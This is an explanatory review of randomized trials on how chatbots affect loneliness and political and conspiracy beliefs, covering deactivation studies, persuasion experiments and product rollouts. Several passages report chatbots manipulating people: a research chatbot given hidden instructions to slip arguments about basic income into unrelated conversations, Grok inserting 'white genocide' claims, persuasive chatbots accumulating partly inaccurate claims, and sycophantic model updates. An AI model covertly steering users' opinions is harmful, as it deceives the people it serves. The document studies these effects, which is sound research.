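404 Media reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other groups. Students felt less negative after talking to the chatbot, Sam, than after writing in the journal, but this temporary improvement in mood did not make them much less lonely. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students responded with less empathy to Sam than to each other. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it.

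The advantage of human partners may have a simpler explanation. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, points out that the student pairs met briefly in person before they started texting. A third of the students in that group swapped contact details at the end, which suggests that some had made a friend. Students can't meet a chatbot in person, so the trial may have measured the value of meeting someone new on campus more than the value of texting with a human.

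The trial was also too small to show that chatbots have no effect on loneliness. With about 99 students per group and adjustment for baseline scores, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.27 SD or more. If a chatbot lowered loneliness by 0.1 SD more than a journal did, the trial would usually have missed the difference. It could also have missed a similarly small increase in loneliness, and UBC's account says that the study does not show that chatbots make people lonelier. The students were not very lonely to begin with, so there was little room for improvement. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, suggests that AI companions could be more useful to isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

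Other trials have given mixed results. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), interacting with a chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with a control group. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* describes research in which a week of daily conversations with a friendly chatbot temporarily eased loneliness. The timing of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. Li told 404 Media that people do feel less lonely if you question them right after a conversation. Scales that people fill out days later about their lives in general measure something different from that immediate feeling.

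Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) ran the largest of these trials, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*. They asked a random half of their sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, reported more depressed feelings, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, gives the sample size as 12,365 and adds that the AI group also spent less time with friends and family in person. The trial ran in January and February 2026, according to its registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*.

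The pre-analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, assumed that 8,000 people would finish the French trial, enough to detect an effect of 0.06 SD. With 12,365 people, the trial could detect a slightly smaller effect. It is far more sensitive than the UBC trial, so the two don't contradict each other. If daily conversations raise loneliness by 0.05 SD, a trial with 99 people per group will almost always miss it. An effect can also be clear in the French data and still be very small for any one person.

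Before the trial, Fréget and colleagues set out reasons to expect either result. Talking to AI might help people make sense of their worries or encourage them to dwell on them, and it might give people the confidence to see friends or take the place of seeing them. The results fit the pessimistic possibilities, but they don't show that AI caused the dwelling. The control group had no daily task, so the treated group differed from it both in using AI more and in spending time every day thinking about their personal lives. A month of diary entries about the same problems might have made people lonelier too. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a third group that kept a diary, like the one at UBC but with longer entries.

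The increase in dinners eaten alone is harder to explain by introspection because the measure is a count of events rather than a feeling, although participants still reported it themselves. Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some people might feel a little less like going out or phoning anyone after an AI conversation.

People who do a daily exercise for researchers often report that it helped, because they assume it is meant to. Here participants said that they enjoyed the conversations but were lonelier, which is not what someone trying to please the researchers would usually say. But some may have believed beforehand that AI is bad for people and found what they expected. A trial like this can't rule that out, because participants know whether they are talking to a chatbot every day.

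Participants in all of these trials talked to a chatbot because they were asked to, which is another limitation. To test whether this matters, Shi and colleagues ran two experiments in which they asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. In the final sample of 944 people, participants rated AI support as better than human support only if they had initially chosen AI. Trials that assign chatbot use to a general sample therefore probably understate how much people who seek it out enjoy it. They might also overstate the harm, if being made to have these conversations makes people who dislike them feel worse. But talking to an AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had wanted it at first, so some people assigned to use a chatbot may later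 choose to use one.

### Taking AI away for two weeks

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay some existing users of a product to stop using it. Zhao and colleagues ran one with 625 ChatGPT users in the United States between May and July 2026. All participants had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month. Most used it for practical purposes, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

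The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to the fourteen-day break from AI assistants and 319 to the one-day break. The browser extension that blocked the assistants also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which includes messages sent from other devices. Participants filled in one survey before the trial, four during it, and short daily questionnaires in between. They filled in a final survey two weeks after they were free to use AI again.

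The effects below are differences between the two-week and one-day groups, in SDs.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.099 | 0.028 |
| Social support | +0.104 | 0.015 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.183 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.137 | 0.053 |
| Number of interactions per day | +0.153 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socializing per day | +0.130 | 0.077 |
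| Time spent working per day | −0.045 | 0.576 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.164 | 0.016 |

People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely and saw more of other people. Neither their emotional state nor their general well-being changed significantly. The difference in social contact grew over the two weeks, which suggests it didn't come only from the novelty of taking part.

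Zhao and colleagues think that AI displaces the small exchanges people have when they need help. Asking a colleague how to phrase an email, for example, can lead to a chat about the weekend, which doesn't happen if the person asks ChatGPT instead. When treated participants were asked how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement and 42.3% described little or no change. Only 7.7% mentioned turning to people for help or interaction that they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 18.8% described seeking out more contact in general and 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. Asking people for help instead of AI may therefore explain only part of the improvement, and spending less time looking at a screen may also contribute.

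The researchers also found that people who had socialized more by the end of the first week were less lonely at the end of the second. In separate models, this pathway accounted for a reduction in loneliness of 0.025 SD through time spent socializing, or 0.054 SD through satisfaction with it. These analyses were exploratory. The researchers did not randomize how much people socialized, and someone who feels less lonely for another reason may well socialize more.

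Zhao and colleagues found no relationship between how much people used AI each day and how much stopping affected their loneliness. This fits the displacement theory poorly, because if AI makes people lonely by replacing human contact, heavier users should gain more from stopping. The effect was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so that giving it up changes more of the day. That is possible, but early adopters differ from later ones in many ways, and age or occupation could produce the same pattern.

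### Weaknesses of the deactivation trial

Dropout is the most serious problem. In the two-week group, 85.9% of people completed the survey at the end of the trial, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. The most likely reason is money, since people in the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI, while people in the one-day group could earn $5.71. When Kirk and colleagues gave every group the same task and pay, dropout did not differ between groups.

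A gap of this kind, called differential attrition, can make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose some people in the one-day group stopped answering surveys because they were busy with friends. Those who remained would be lonelier on average than the original group, so the two-week group would look better by comparison. If the people who dropped out were struggling instead, the estimate would understate the true benefit.

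If the one-day group had responded at the same rate as the two-week group, about 37 more of its members would have finished. If the 0.099 SD effect is treated as a simple difference between finishers, those 37 would need to have been 0.73 SD less lonely than the rest of their group to reduce it to zero. That is hard to believe, but a gap of only 0.08 SD would be enough to make the effect no longer statistically significant.

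Fréget and colleagues registered a stricter check for the French trial, called Lee bounds. Researchers remove people from the group with the higher response rate until the two rates match, first removing those who ended up loneliest relative to their starting scores, then repeating the calculation with the least lonely removed instead. They would remove about 36 of the 263 people in the two-week group who finished. If scores follow a bell curve and have the retest correlation quoted earlier, the bounds run from a fall in loneliness of about 0.27 SD to a rise of about 0.07 SD. The true effect is unlikely to be near either end, but the range includes zero.

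Zhao and colleagues dealt with dropout by assuming it depended only on things they had recorded, such as earlier loneliness scores. Neither this assumption nor the weighted analysis mentioned earlier helps if people left because of something that happened during the trial. The researchers also departed from their registered plan by using all the survey waves and adjusting for demographics, though leaving out the demographics made little difference.

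Compliance is less of a worry. Among people who finished, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group kept entirely to the rules. The main analysis compares the groups as assigned, so it includes people who broke the rules. Dividing the effect by 0.81 gives 0.12 SD for those who complied. That is probably a little high, because one message in two weeks counted as a violation, and many of the people who broke the rules must have stayed off AI most of the time. The extension could not detect use of another company's chatbot on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants to report it. Undetected violations would make the estimated effect too small.

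The trial also included only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Of the 7,900 ChatGPT users the researchers screened, 2,895 were willing. Someone who needs ChatGPT for work, or who talks to it every night because there is nobody else, would probably ask for more. ChatGPT may affect these people the most, for good or bad. Giving up AI is easy for someone who can turn to helpful colleagues and nearby family instead, but someone without them might have to go without help.

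Demand effects are another concern, because people who have agreed to give up AI for two weeks know what the study is about, and many will have read that technology makes people lonely. Zhao and colleagues tried to limit these effects by having the control group stop for one day, so that both groups experienced quitting. The lack of improvement in emotional state is also some evidence against demand effects, since people who wanted to tell the researchers that quitting was good for them would probably have reported feeling happier as well as less lonely.

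In the follow-up survey two weeks after the trial, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group did, by 0.43 SD. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. These records are noisy and leave out other assistants, so people may have been telling the truth. If they exaggerated how much they had cut down, though, they may also have exaggerated how much less lonely they felt, and the claim that the benefit lasted rests on that self-report. Only 442 of the original 625 people answered the survey, and response rates still differed between the groups by about 11 percentage points.

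The trial is reasonable evidence that some regular users feel less lonely during a break from AI, but much weaker evidence about the size of the effect. OpenAI helped pay the participants but had no role in the design or analysis, so there is no reason to think the funding biased the result towards finding harm.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

Economists used deactivation to study social media before anyone tried it with chatbots, and Zhao and colleagues borrowed from that work the idea of a control group that stops briefly. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues ran two such experiments with Meta, one on nearly 20,000 Facebook users and one on more than 15,000 Instagram users. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2026) reports the results on mood. The treated groups deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020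 US election, and the control groups did so for only the first of those weeks.

Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram for six weeks improved it by 0.041 SD. These effects are small for products that people often blame for making them unhappy. The control groups lived through the same election, so the campaign can't explain the effects by itself. It could still have changed their size, since people who leave Facebook during a bitter campaign also miss a lot of political arguments.

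Zhao and colleagues found no change in emotional state, but their trial was too small to reliably detect an effect the size of Facebook's. If giving up AI improved emotional state as much as giving up Facebook did, a trial without baseline data would need about 4,400 people per group to detect it reliably. Zhao and colleagues started with about 300 per group. Even with baseline data, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.20 SD or more at follow-up, which is more than three times the Facebook effect. This result is therefore compatible with AI having the same effect on mood as Facebook, no effect, or a modest effect in the opposite direction.

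The result for loneliness is harder to compare. The effects of 0.10 SD after two weeks and 0.06 SD after six are for different outcomes, and small trials that reach significance tend to overestimate effects. It is therefore too early to conclude from the larger figure that ChatGPT is worse for people than Facebook. A chatbot trial with 10,000 people per group could answer the question, and the experiments with Meta show that a deactivation study of that size is feasible.

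### Why adding and removing a chatbot differ

The French and American trials did not measure the same effect, partly because they changed different activities. Participants in the French trial added AI conversations about their personal lives and became lonelier, while those in the American trial gave up AI help with recipes and emails and became less lonely. Even if both trials had changed the same activity, adding it and removing it would not have given the same result.

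To see why, write a person's loneliness as Y(past, now). The first entry is 1 if the person has used chatbots for the past two years and 0 if not. The second is 1 if the person is using them at present and 0 if not. A trial that gives chatbots to newcomers measures

Y(0,1) − Y(0,0).

A trial that takes them away from established users measures

Y(1,0) − Y(1,1).

For a population in which chatbots have become normal, the interesting quantity is the difference between living with them for years and never having had them, or Y(1,1) − Y(0,0). It splits into two parts:

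Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] + [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)].

A deactivation trial measures the first bracket, with the sign reversed. It can't measure the second, which is the lasting effect of past use on someone who has just stopped. Suppose a man has lunch every week with a former colleague, mainly to talk through problems at work. He starts taking the problems to ChatGPT instead, and after a year the lunches have stopped. If he gives up ChatGPT for two weeks, the lunches may not resume. The trial would record little or no change in his loneliness, even though he lost a friend through using ChatGPT.

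The second bracket could also be a benefit. Someone who used a chatbot to practise difficult conversations might have repaired a relationship with a sister, and that repair would last after they stopped using the chatbot. So the 0.10 SD from the trial by Zhao and colleagues could be larger or smaller than the full effect of years of use.

Trials with newcomers avoid this problem because participants start without chatbots. But they would have to run for years to capture slow changes, and keeping a control group away from ChatGPT for that long is hard. Zhao and colleagues also note that the number of people who have never used AI is shrinking. Those who remain have increasingly chosen not to use it, so their responses to a chatbot are weak evidence of how it affects everyone else. In the French trial, by contrast, the control group continued its existing AI use, so the trial measured the effect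 of more personal conversations on a population that already included many users.

### Effects that need a whole community

Both kinds of trial change the habits of scattered individuals, so they miss the spillover effects described earlier. For example, a student who gives up ChatGPT while her classmates keep asking it their questions may find no study group to join, whereas a whole class that quit might form one.

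The error can also run in the other direction. Some participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues took their questions to coworkers, who apparently had time to answer, perhaps because they were still using AI. If a whole office gave it up, everyone would have more questions and less patience for other people's, and the extra contact might be less pleasant.

Researchers could randomize the share of each community that they ask to stop using AI. In some university halls they would ask nobody, in others a quarter of the residents, and in others three quarters. They could then compare residents across halls. Differences among those not asked to stop would show how people are affected by the habits of those around them, and differences among those asked would show whether quitting works better when others do it too.

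Such a trial would have to be large. With 100 residents per hall and 1% of the variation in loneliness lying between halls, detecting a difference of 0.05 SD between two of these conditions would take about 125 halls per condition. Good baseline data would reduce that number considerably, but even half as many halls would require dozens of universities to cooperate. The residents would also still live in a country where their families, lecturers and future employers used AI.

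## Experiments that change what the chatbot argues

An experiment that takes a chatbot away measures the combined effect of everything about it. To test whether the chatbot's arguments change people's beliefs, researchers keep access the same and randomize what it argues. Most of these experiments last a few minutes and find large effects. One that followed people through eight weeks of everyday use found an effect about a tenth as large as that of a single conversation.

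### Persuasion in a single conversation

In a survey experiment on persuasion, researchers pay people to rate a claim or a candidate, discuss it with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and rate it again. The comparison group usually chats about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that backed one of the two leading candidates, and it changed people's preferences by more than video adverts typically do. In the US experiment, more than 2,300 people talked to a chatbot for about six minutes, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. People whose chatbot backed the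 candidate they opposed moved towards that candidate by up to about four points out of 100, while a chatbot that agreed with them had little effect. An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure produced shifts of ten points or more. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai's commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

Chatbots have had larger effects on conspiracy beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a chatbot argue against the specific reasons believers gave for their theories. The conversations lowered belief by about 20% across 2,190 participants, and the reduction lasted at least two months. *Just the Facts* reports effects of 0.79 and 1.15 SD in the two original experiments.

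A later study found smaller effects. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested days-old conspiracy theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A debunking conversation lowered belief by about seven points out of 100 (0.37 to 0.38 SD) compared with an irrelevant chat, and by about six points compared with reading a list of the known facts. The evidence that the effect carried over to later events was mixed. Two months after the first experiment, people who had had the debunking conversation were less suspicious about a second attempt on Trump's life. But about a month after the second experiment, they were just as likely as other participants to see a conspiracy behind a mass shooting at a church in Michigan.

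The latest pooled estimate comes from the AI Trials Observatory, a continually updated review of randomized trials by Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg. Velez and colleagues report that in its first release, in November 2026, the average reduction in conspiracy belief was 0.45 SD across nine trials. That figure does not apply to political attitudes in general. It may also look large partly because these trials recruit only believers, which makes the SD smaller.

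In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a chatbot that argued for a conspiracy theory increased people's belief in it, and people rated that chatbot more positively than one that debunked the theory. A corrective conversation afterwards reversed the increase.

Chatbots now persuade people better than professionals do. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers, champion debaters and others in 18,978 conversations. The AI was more persuasive even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could earn a £1,000 bonus. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts its lead over the debaters and canvassers at about five points. The AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for a charity,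 so its influence isn't limited to survey answers.

Much of this advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can deliver quickly. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and length. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* describes a similar conclusion from the trials by Lin and colleagues and from a 2025 UK study in *Science* by Hackenburg and another team. In both, chatbots persuaded people mainly by accumulating factual claims, some of them inaccurate. In *Just the Facts*, researchers removed one feature of the debunking conversations at a time. Halving the length of the replies or replacing the conversation with a single tailored message made little difference. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the AI to argue without facts or evidence.

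### From one conversation to a population

All of these experiments measure how much a persuasive conversation changes people's minds, given that they have one. Participants discuss the assigned subject because researchers pay them to. The effect on a whole population also depends on how often such conversations happen:

aggregate shift among users = share of users exposed × average effect per exposed user.

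If 1% of a chatbot's users had a conversation that moved them by 0.36 SD, the average across all users would move by only 0.0036 SD. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues said they did not know whether people would keep up political discussions with AI that demand effort outside a survey.

Multiplying the effect per person from a survey experiment by the share of users who talk about politics would be risky. Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change. People in survey experiments may also react differently because they know what the chatbot is for. Nature Asia (2025) raises this concern about the election experiments, in which participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. It would be better to measure both exposure and its effect in the same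 people while they use a chatbot for their own purposes.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla designed their trial to test what a subtler attempt to influence users might achieve. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and file uploads, so people could use it in place of ChatGPT. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.

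Researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For four weeks, participants used the service for everyday tasks, some of them paid, such as planning trips. Their average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups for eight weeks. In one group of 1,422, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue briefly against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the conversation touched on a related subject. The other 1,738 people used an ordinary chatbot. In the final survey, 632 of these 1,738 also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while everyone else in the trial chatted about autumn. The researchers could therefore compare covert persuasion with a standard survey experiment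 on the same issue, with the same questions and recruitment method.

About 81% of each group answered the final survey, so the trial did not have the unequal dropout that weakened the deactivation study by Zhao and colleagues.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because politicians rarely discuss it, so opinions on it should be easier to change. Basic income also connects naturally to everyday subjects such as jobs and money, whereas abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations on the service. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, or about two of the roughly 65 that the average person in that group had over the eight weeks. 60% of the group encountered at least one mention.

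The 0.034 SD effect of the covert arguments amounts to 0.05 points on a five-point scale. One open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points. The researchers also expressed these effects as votes in an imaginary ballot, counting support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote for it. Covert persuasion changed the vote by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points for the open conversation. The 21-point figure may overstate how many people would change their votes, because a supporter who became neutral counted as a vote against.

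### Why the open conversation had a larger effect

Low exposure is only part of the explanation. The 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes people who were never exposed, meaning they had no conversation that argued the assigned side. Dividing it by the 51-point rise in exposure gives the 0.068 SD quoted earlier, which is the complier effect, the average effect on people whose exposure changed because of their assignment.

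The calculation assumes that nobody would have encountered the arguments with the ordinary chatbot but not with the persuasive one. This is a safe assumption here, since fewer than 1% of people with the ordinary chatbot encountered them at all. The calculation also assumes that the hidden instructions affected attitudes only through conversations that argued the assigned side. This is less certain, because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without clearly taking that side. If those mentions also moved people in the intended direction, 0.068 SD is an overestimate.

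Low exposure explains only part of the small effect. If it were the only reason, exposed people would have moved as far as those who had the open conversation, and the whole group's average would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD. The actual average was less than a fifth of that. Even the top of the 95% interval for the complier effect, 0.136 SD, is well below 0.36 SD. The tenfold gap therefore breaks down into roughly a factor of two for exposure and a factor of five for a weaker effect on each exposed person.

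Timing explains some of the weaker effect. The researchers asked about the open conversation in the same survey, but most people had encountered the covert arguments days or weeks earlier. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation with an opening for basic income within 24 hours of the final survey. Among them, the complier effect was 0.14 SD, about twice the overall figure. The researchers chose this comparison after the fact, and the people in it selected themselves by what they talked about, so it is only a rough guide.

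An earlier experiment on the same service also shows that effects can fade quickly. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. They randomly assigned some participants a version with hidden instructions to stress social media's benefits for mental health, and gave the others a balanced version. The table compares the results with those of the main trial.

| What people experienced | When researchers measured attitudes | Effect (SD) |
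|---|---|---|
| One open conversation about basic income | In the same survey | 0.36 |
| Hidden slant in conversations about social media | While the slant was active | 0.17 |
| Hidden slant in conversations about social media | Three weeks later | 0.10 |
| Hidden slant in conversations about social media | About nine weeks later | 0.03 |
| Covert arguments about basic income, complier effect | Within a day of a possible opening | 0.14 |
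| Covert arguments about basic income, complier effect | End of the eight weeks | 0.068 |
| Covert arguments about basic income, everyone assigned | End of the eight weeks | 0.034 |

If the effect of the open conversation faded as quickly as the slant on social media, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.21 SD after three weeks and 0.06 SD after nine. If it faded like the effects in the election experiments, it would be about 0.12 SD after a month. The follow-up survey that Velez and colleagues cancelled would have tested whether the advantage of an open conversation shrinks this much within weeks.

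The social media experiment also suggests that hiding the aim does not by itself prevent persuasion, since the slant had a sizeable effect when people spent the conversation on the subject. But the issue was different and the researchers did not preregister the experiment, so comparing its effect directly with 0.36 SD would be unwise.

The covert arguments about basic income were also brief. In a typical conversation that included them, the sentences naming basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Brevity alone may not be the problem, since shorter replies worked well in *Just the Facts*, but those replies addressed a person's own reasons for believing something. A passing remark about basic income in a conversation about, say, a household budget leaves little room for evidence, and the user may care only about the budget.

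The models themselves could persuade people. In a separate experiment before the trial, single conversations about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. These figures and the 0.36 SD may include a demand effect, since the purpose of an open conversation is obvious and participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. People with the covert version had less reason to do this.

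Velez and colleagues also tested whether more exposure led to more persuasion. They used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their attitudes moved no further than the bottom third's. This rules out a large effect per conversation but not a small one. The overall result implies a shift of about 0.03 SD per persuasive conversation. At that rate, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, and the trial was too small to detect such a difference reliably.

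### How far the estimate can be trusted

The estimate was significant only on the one-sided test. Its two-sided 95% interval runs from zero to 0.069 SD, so the covert arguments may have had no effect, or one twice as large as estimated.

After five weeks, only a third of the treated group had encountered a mention of basic income, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Exposure almost doubled over the remaining three weeks. The researchers estimate that reaching the same share without these changes would have taken eleven more weeks. The comparison between the three groups is still fair because they all got the new features, but the hidden instructions alone would have reached fewer people. With a third of people exposed and the same effect on each, the average shift would have been about 0.02 SD.

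Payment could have affected the result in either direction. Participants earned $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations, which probably gave the chatbot more opportunities to argue. But participants who started conversations only to reach ten were unlikely to read the replies closely.

Participants also knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, and such warnings can reduce persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Some first read a short notice explaining that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and that chatbots may present information selectively. The notice reduced the change in attitudes by 48%. In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, telling people that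 the AI would try to change their minds did not substantially weaken the debunking. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes.

In the trial by Velez and colleagues, people read the warning in the consent form weeks before the covert arguments began, so it probably influenced them less than a notice shown just before a conversation would have. Even if the warning halved the effect, covert persuasion would have moved the attitudes of unwarned people by only about 0.07 SD. People who had the open conversation read the same form, so the warning can't easily explain the difference between the covert and open methods.

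The result is harder to extend to other issues and methods. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarized issues or in a high-profile election. Even on basic income, the effect varied by direction. Opponents moved 0.057 SD towards the policy, while supporters moved 0.022 SD away from it. This may be because the chatbot worked in arguments for basic income more easily than arguments against it. A company could also go further than the researchers did, for example by training a model to be more persuasive or having it draw on biased sources. People who had relied on a chatbot for years might trust it more than participants did after four weeks.

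### What covert persuasion could do to a population

The trial offers some reassurance about secret changes to a chatbot's instructions. Even with an issue that favoured persuasion and extra help with exposure, the effect was about as large as those found for campaign advertisements. Many participants also seem to have noticed something. Compared with people who had the ordinary chatbot, they were more likely to think their chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it, a drop about three times as large as the shift in attitudes.

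It is less clear whether customers would leave. The treated group trusted the chatbot about as much as the others and sent a similar number of messages, but the researchers were paying them to keep using it. The results on bias and willingness to continue were also only just significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.049).

A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise the issue more often or argue more forcefully. Participants were much more likely to notice a persuasion attempt in the open conversation than in the chat about autumn, a difference of 1.55 SD. More frequent or forceful arguments would also be easier for outside auditors to find. Velez and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to make persuasion both effective and undetectable by changing instructions alone.

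Tadepalli goes further, arguing that there is no evidence of AI persuasion in real-world use. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues more cautiously that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence. The lack of visible effects is a good reason to doubt that chatbots are already causing huge changes in opinion, but it doesn't rule out a shift of 0.03 SD, which nobody would notice without an experiment.

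The trial's estimate isn't a measure of the shift in public opinion, because the chatbot argued for basic income with some users and against it with others. Average support in the treated group barely changed, since opponents moved slightly towards basic income and supporters moved slightly away. A company that wanted a particular outcome would push everyone the same way, and people who already agreed would have less room to move. If a third of users opposed basic income, as in this trial, and only they moved, by 0.057 SD, average support among all users would rise by about 0.02 SD. If 30% of adults used the chatbot, average support among all adults would rise by about 0.006 SD.

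Velez and colleagues nevertheless warn that an effect of the size they found could matter in a close election. If 30% of voters use the same chatbot and it moves 1% of them from the other side to the side the company favors, that side gains 0.3 percentage points and the other loses 0.3, so the margin changes by 0.6 points. If the 1% applies only to users who favor the other side, and they are a third of all users, the margin changes by about 0.2 points. Either change could decide a very close vote, although the 1% estimate is uncertain and the true figure could be zero.

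Opinion polls would probably not reveal such a change. By the two-group rule, detecting a difference of 0.3 percentage points in an evenly divided vote would take about 436,000 people per group. One group would also have to be otherwise similar voters whose chatbot had not changed, and no such group would exist if a company changed the instructions for all its users at once.

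## Randomized rollouts inside live products

A company can create a comparison group by giving a new version to some users, chosen at random, while the rest keep the old one. Software usually assigns the versions by applying a formula to each account number. The result is unrelated to any trait of the user, and it is always the same for a given account, so each user gets the same version on every visit.

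Such a rollout avoids several weaknesses of the trials described so far. People use the chatbot for their own reasons, and nobody pays them to start or stop. Users who don't know there are two versions can't guess which answers the researchers hope for. The groups can also contain millions of people.

### How a company can randomize

The simplest design is an A/B test, in which two random groups use different versions over the same days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI tests promising models on a small number of users and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The control group uses the old version rather than no chatbot. The comparison lasts only until the company chooses a version. If that takes a week, a questionnaire about the past two weeks will mostly miss the effect.

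In a staged rollout, the company gives the new version to a growing share of users, perhaps 1%, then 10%, then everyone. Those still using the old version are the comparison group. This works only if the company chooses the order at random. If paying subscribers go first, the early and late groups differ in income and in how much they use the chatbot. The comparison ends when everyone has the new version, which can happen quickly. OpenAI began releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Even with a random order, researchers would have had about a day to compare the groups, enough to detect an effect on that evening's mood but not on loneliness.

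A holdout lasts longer, because the company keeps a small random group on the old version, or without a feature such as memory, for months after everyone else gets the update. Since the other users vastly outnumber the holdout, the minimum detectable effect depends almost entirely on n, the number of people in the holdout who answer the survey, and equals 2.8/√n SD. With 30,000 answers, it is 0.016 SD. If 5% of people answer, the company needs to hold back 600,000 people to get that many answers, which is 0.05% of the 1.2 billion who now use ChatGPT each week.

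A holdout can last only as long as the company keeps the old version running. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, about 21 months after its launch, and that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day. Those users had chosen to stay with GPT-4o, partly because they found its successor cold, so they could not substitute for a randomly assigned holdout. A company may also have good reason to end a holdout early. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (New York Times, 2025) that experts consider GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, safer for people in distress. Keeping a random group on GPT-4o for another year would have made a good experiment, but it would have withheld those improvements from the group.

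Companies can also randomize an offer, such as a free month of a voice feature. This separates the extra use the offer causes from the use people would have chosen anyway. The comparison lasts until the offer expires or everyone gets it, though some people may keep the habit. Most people ignore offers, so the average effect is heavily diluted. If the free month raises the share of people using voice from 20% to 30%, and using voice changes loneliness by 0.05 SD, the two groups will differ by only 0.005 SD. Detecting that takes about 630,000 survey answers per group. If the offer affects loneliness only through voice use, researchers can divide the difference by the ten-point rise in use to estimate the complier effect, which is the effect on people the offer persuaded to use voice. They may be quite unlike people who already talk to the chatbot every night.

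Finally, a company can launch a product in randomly chosen regions before the others. For a new product, this compares having access with not having it, although people in the waiting regions can still use a rival product. For a new version, it compares the new version with the old one. The comparison ends when the company launches everywhere, and it weakens sooner if people get around the regional limits.

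### The Facebook experiment of 2012

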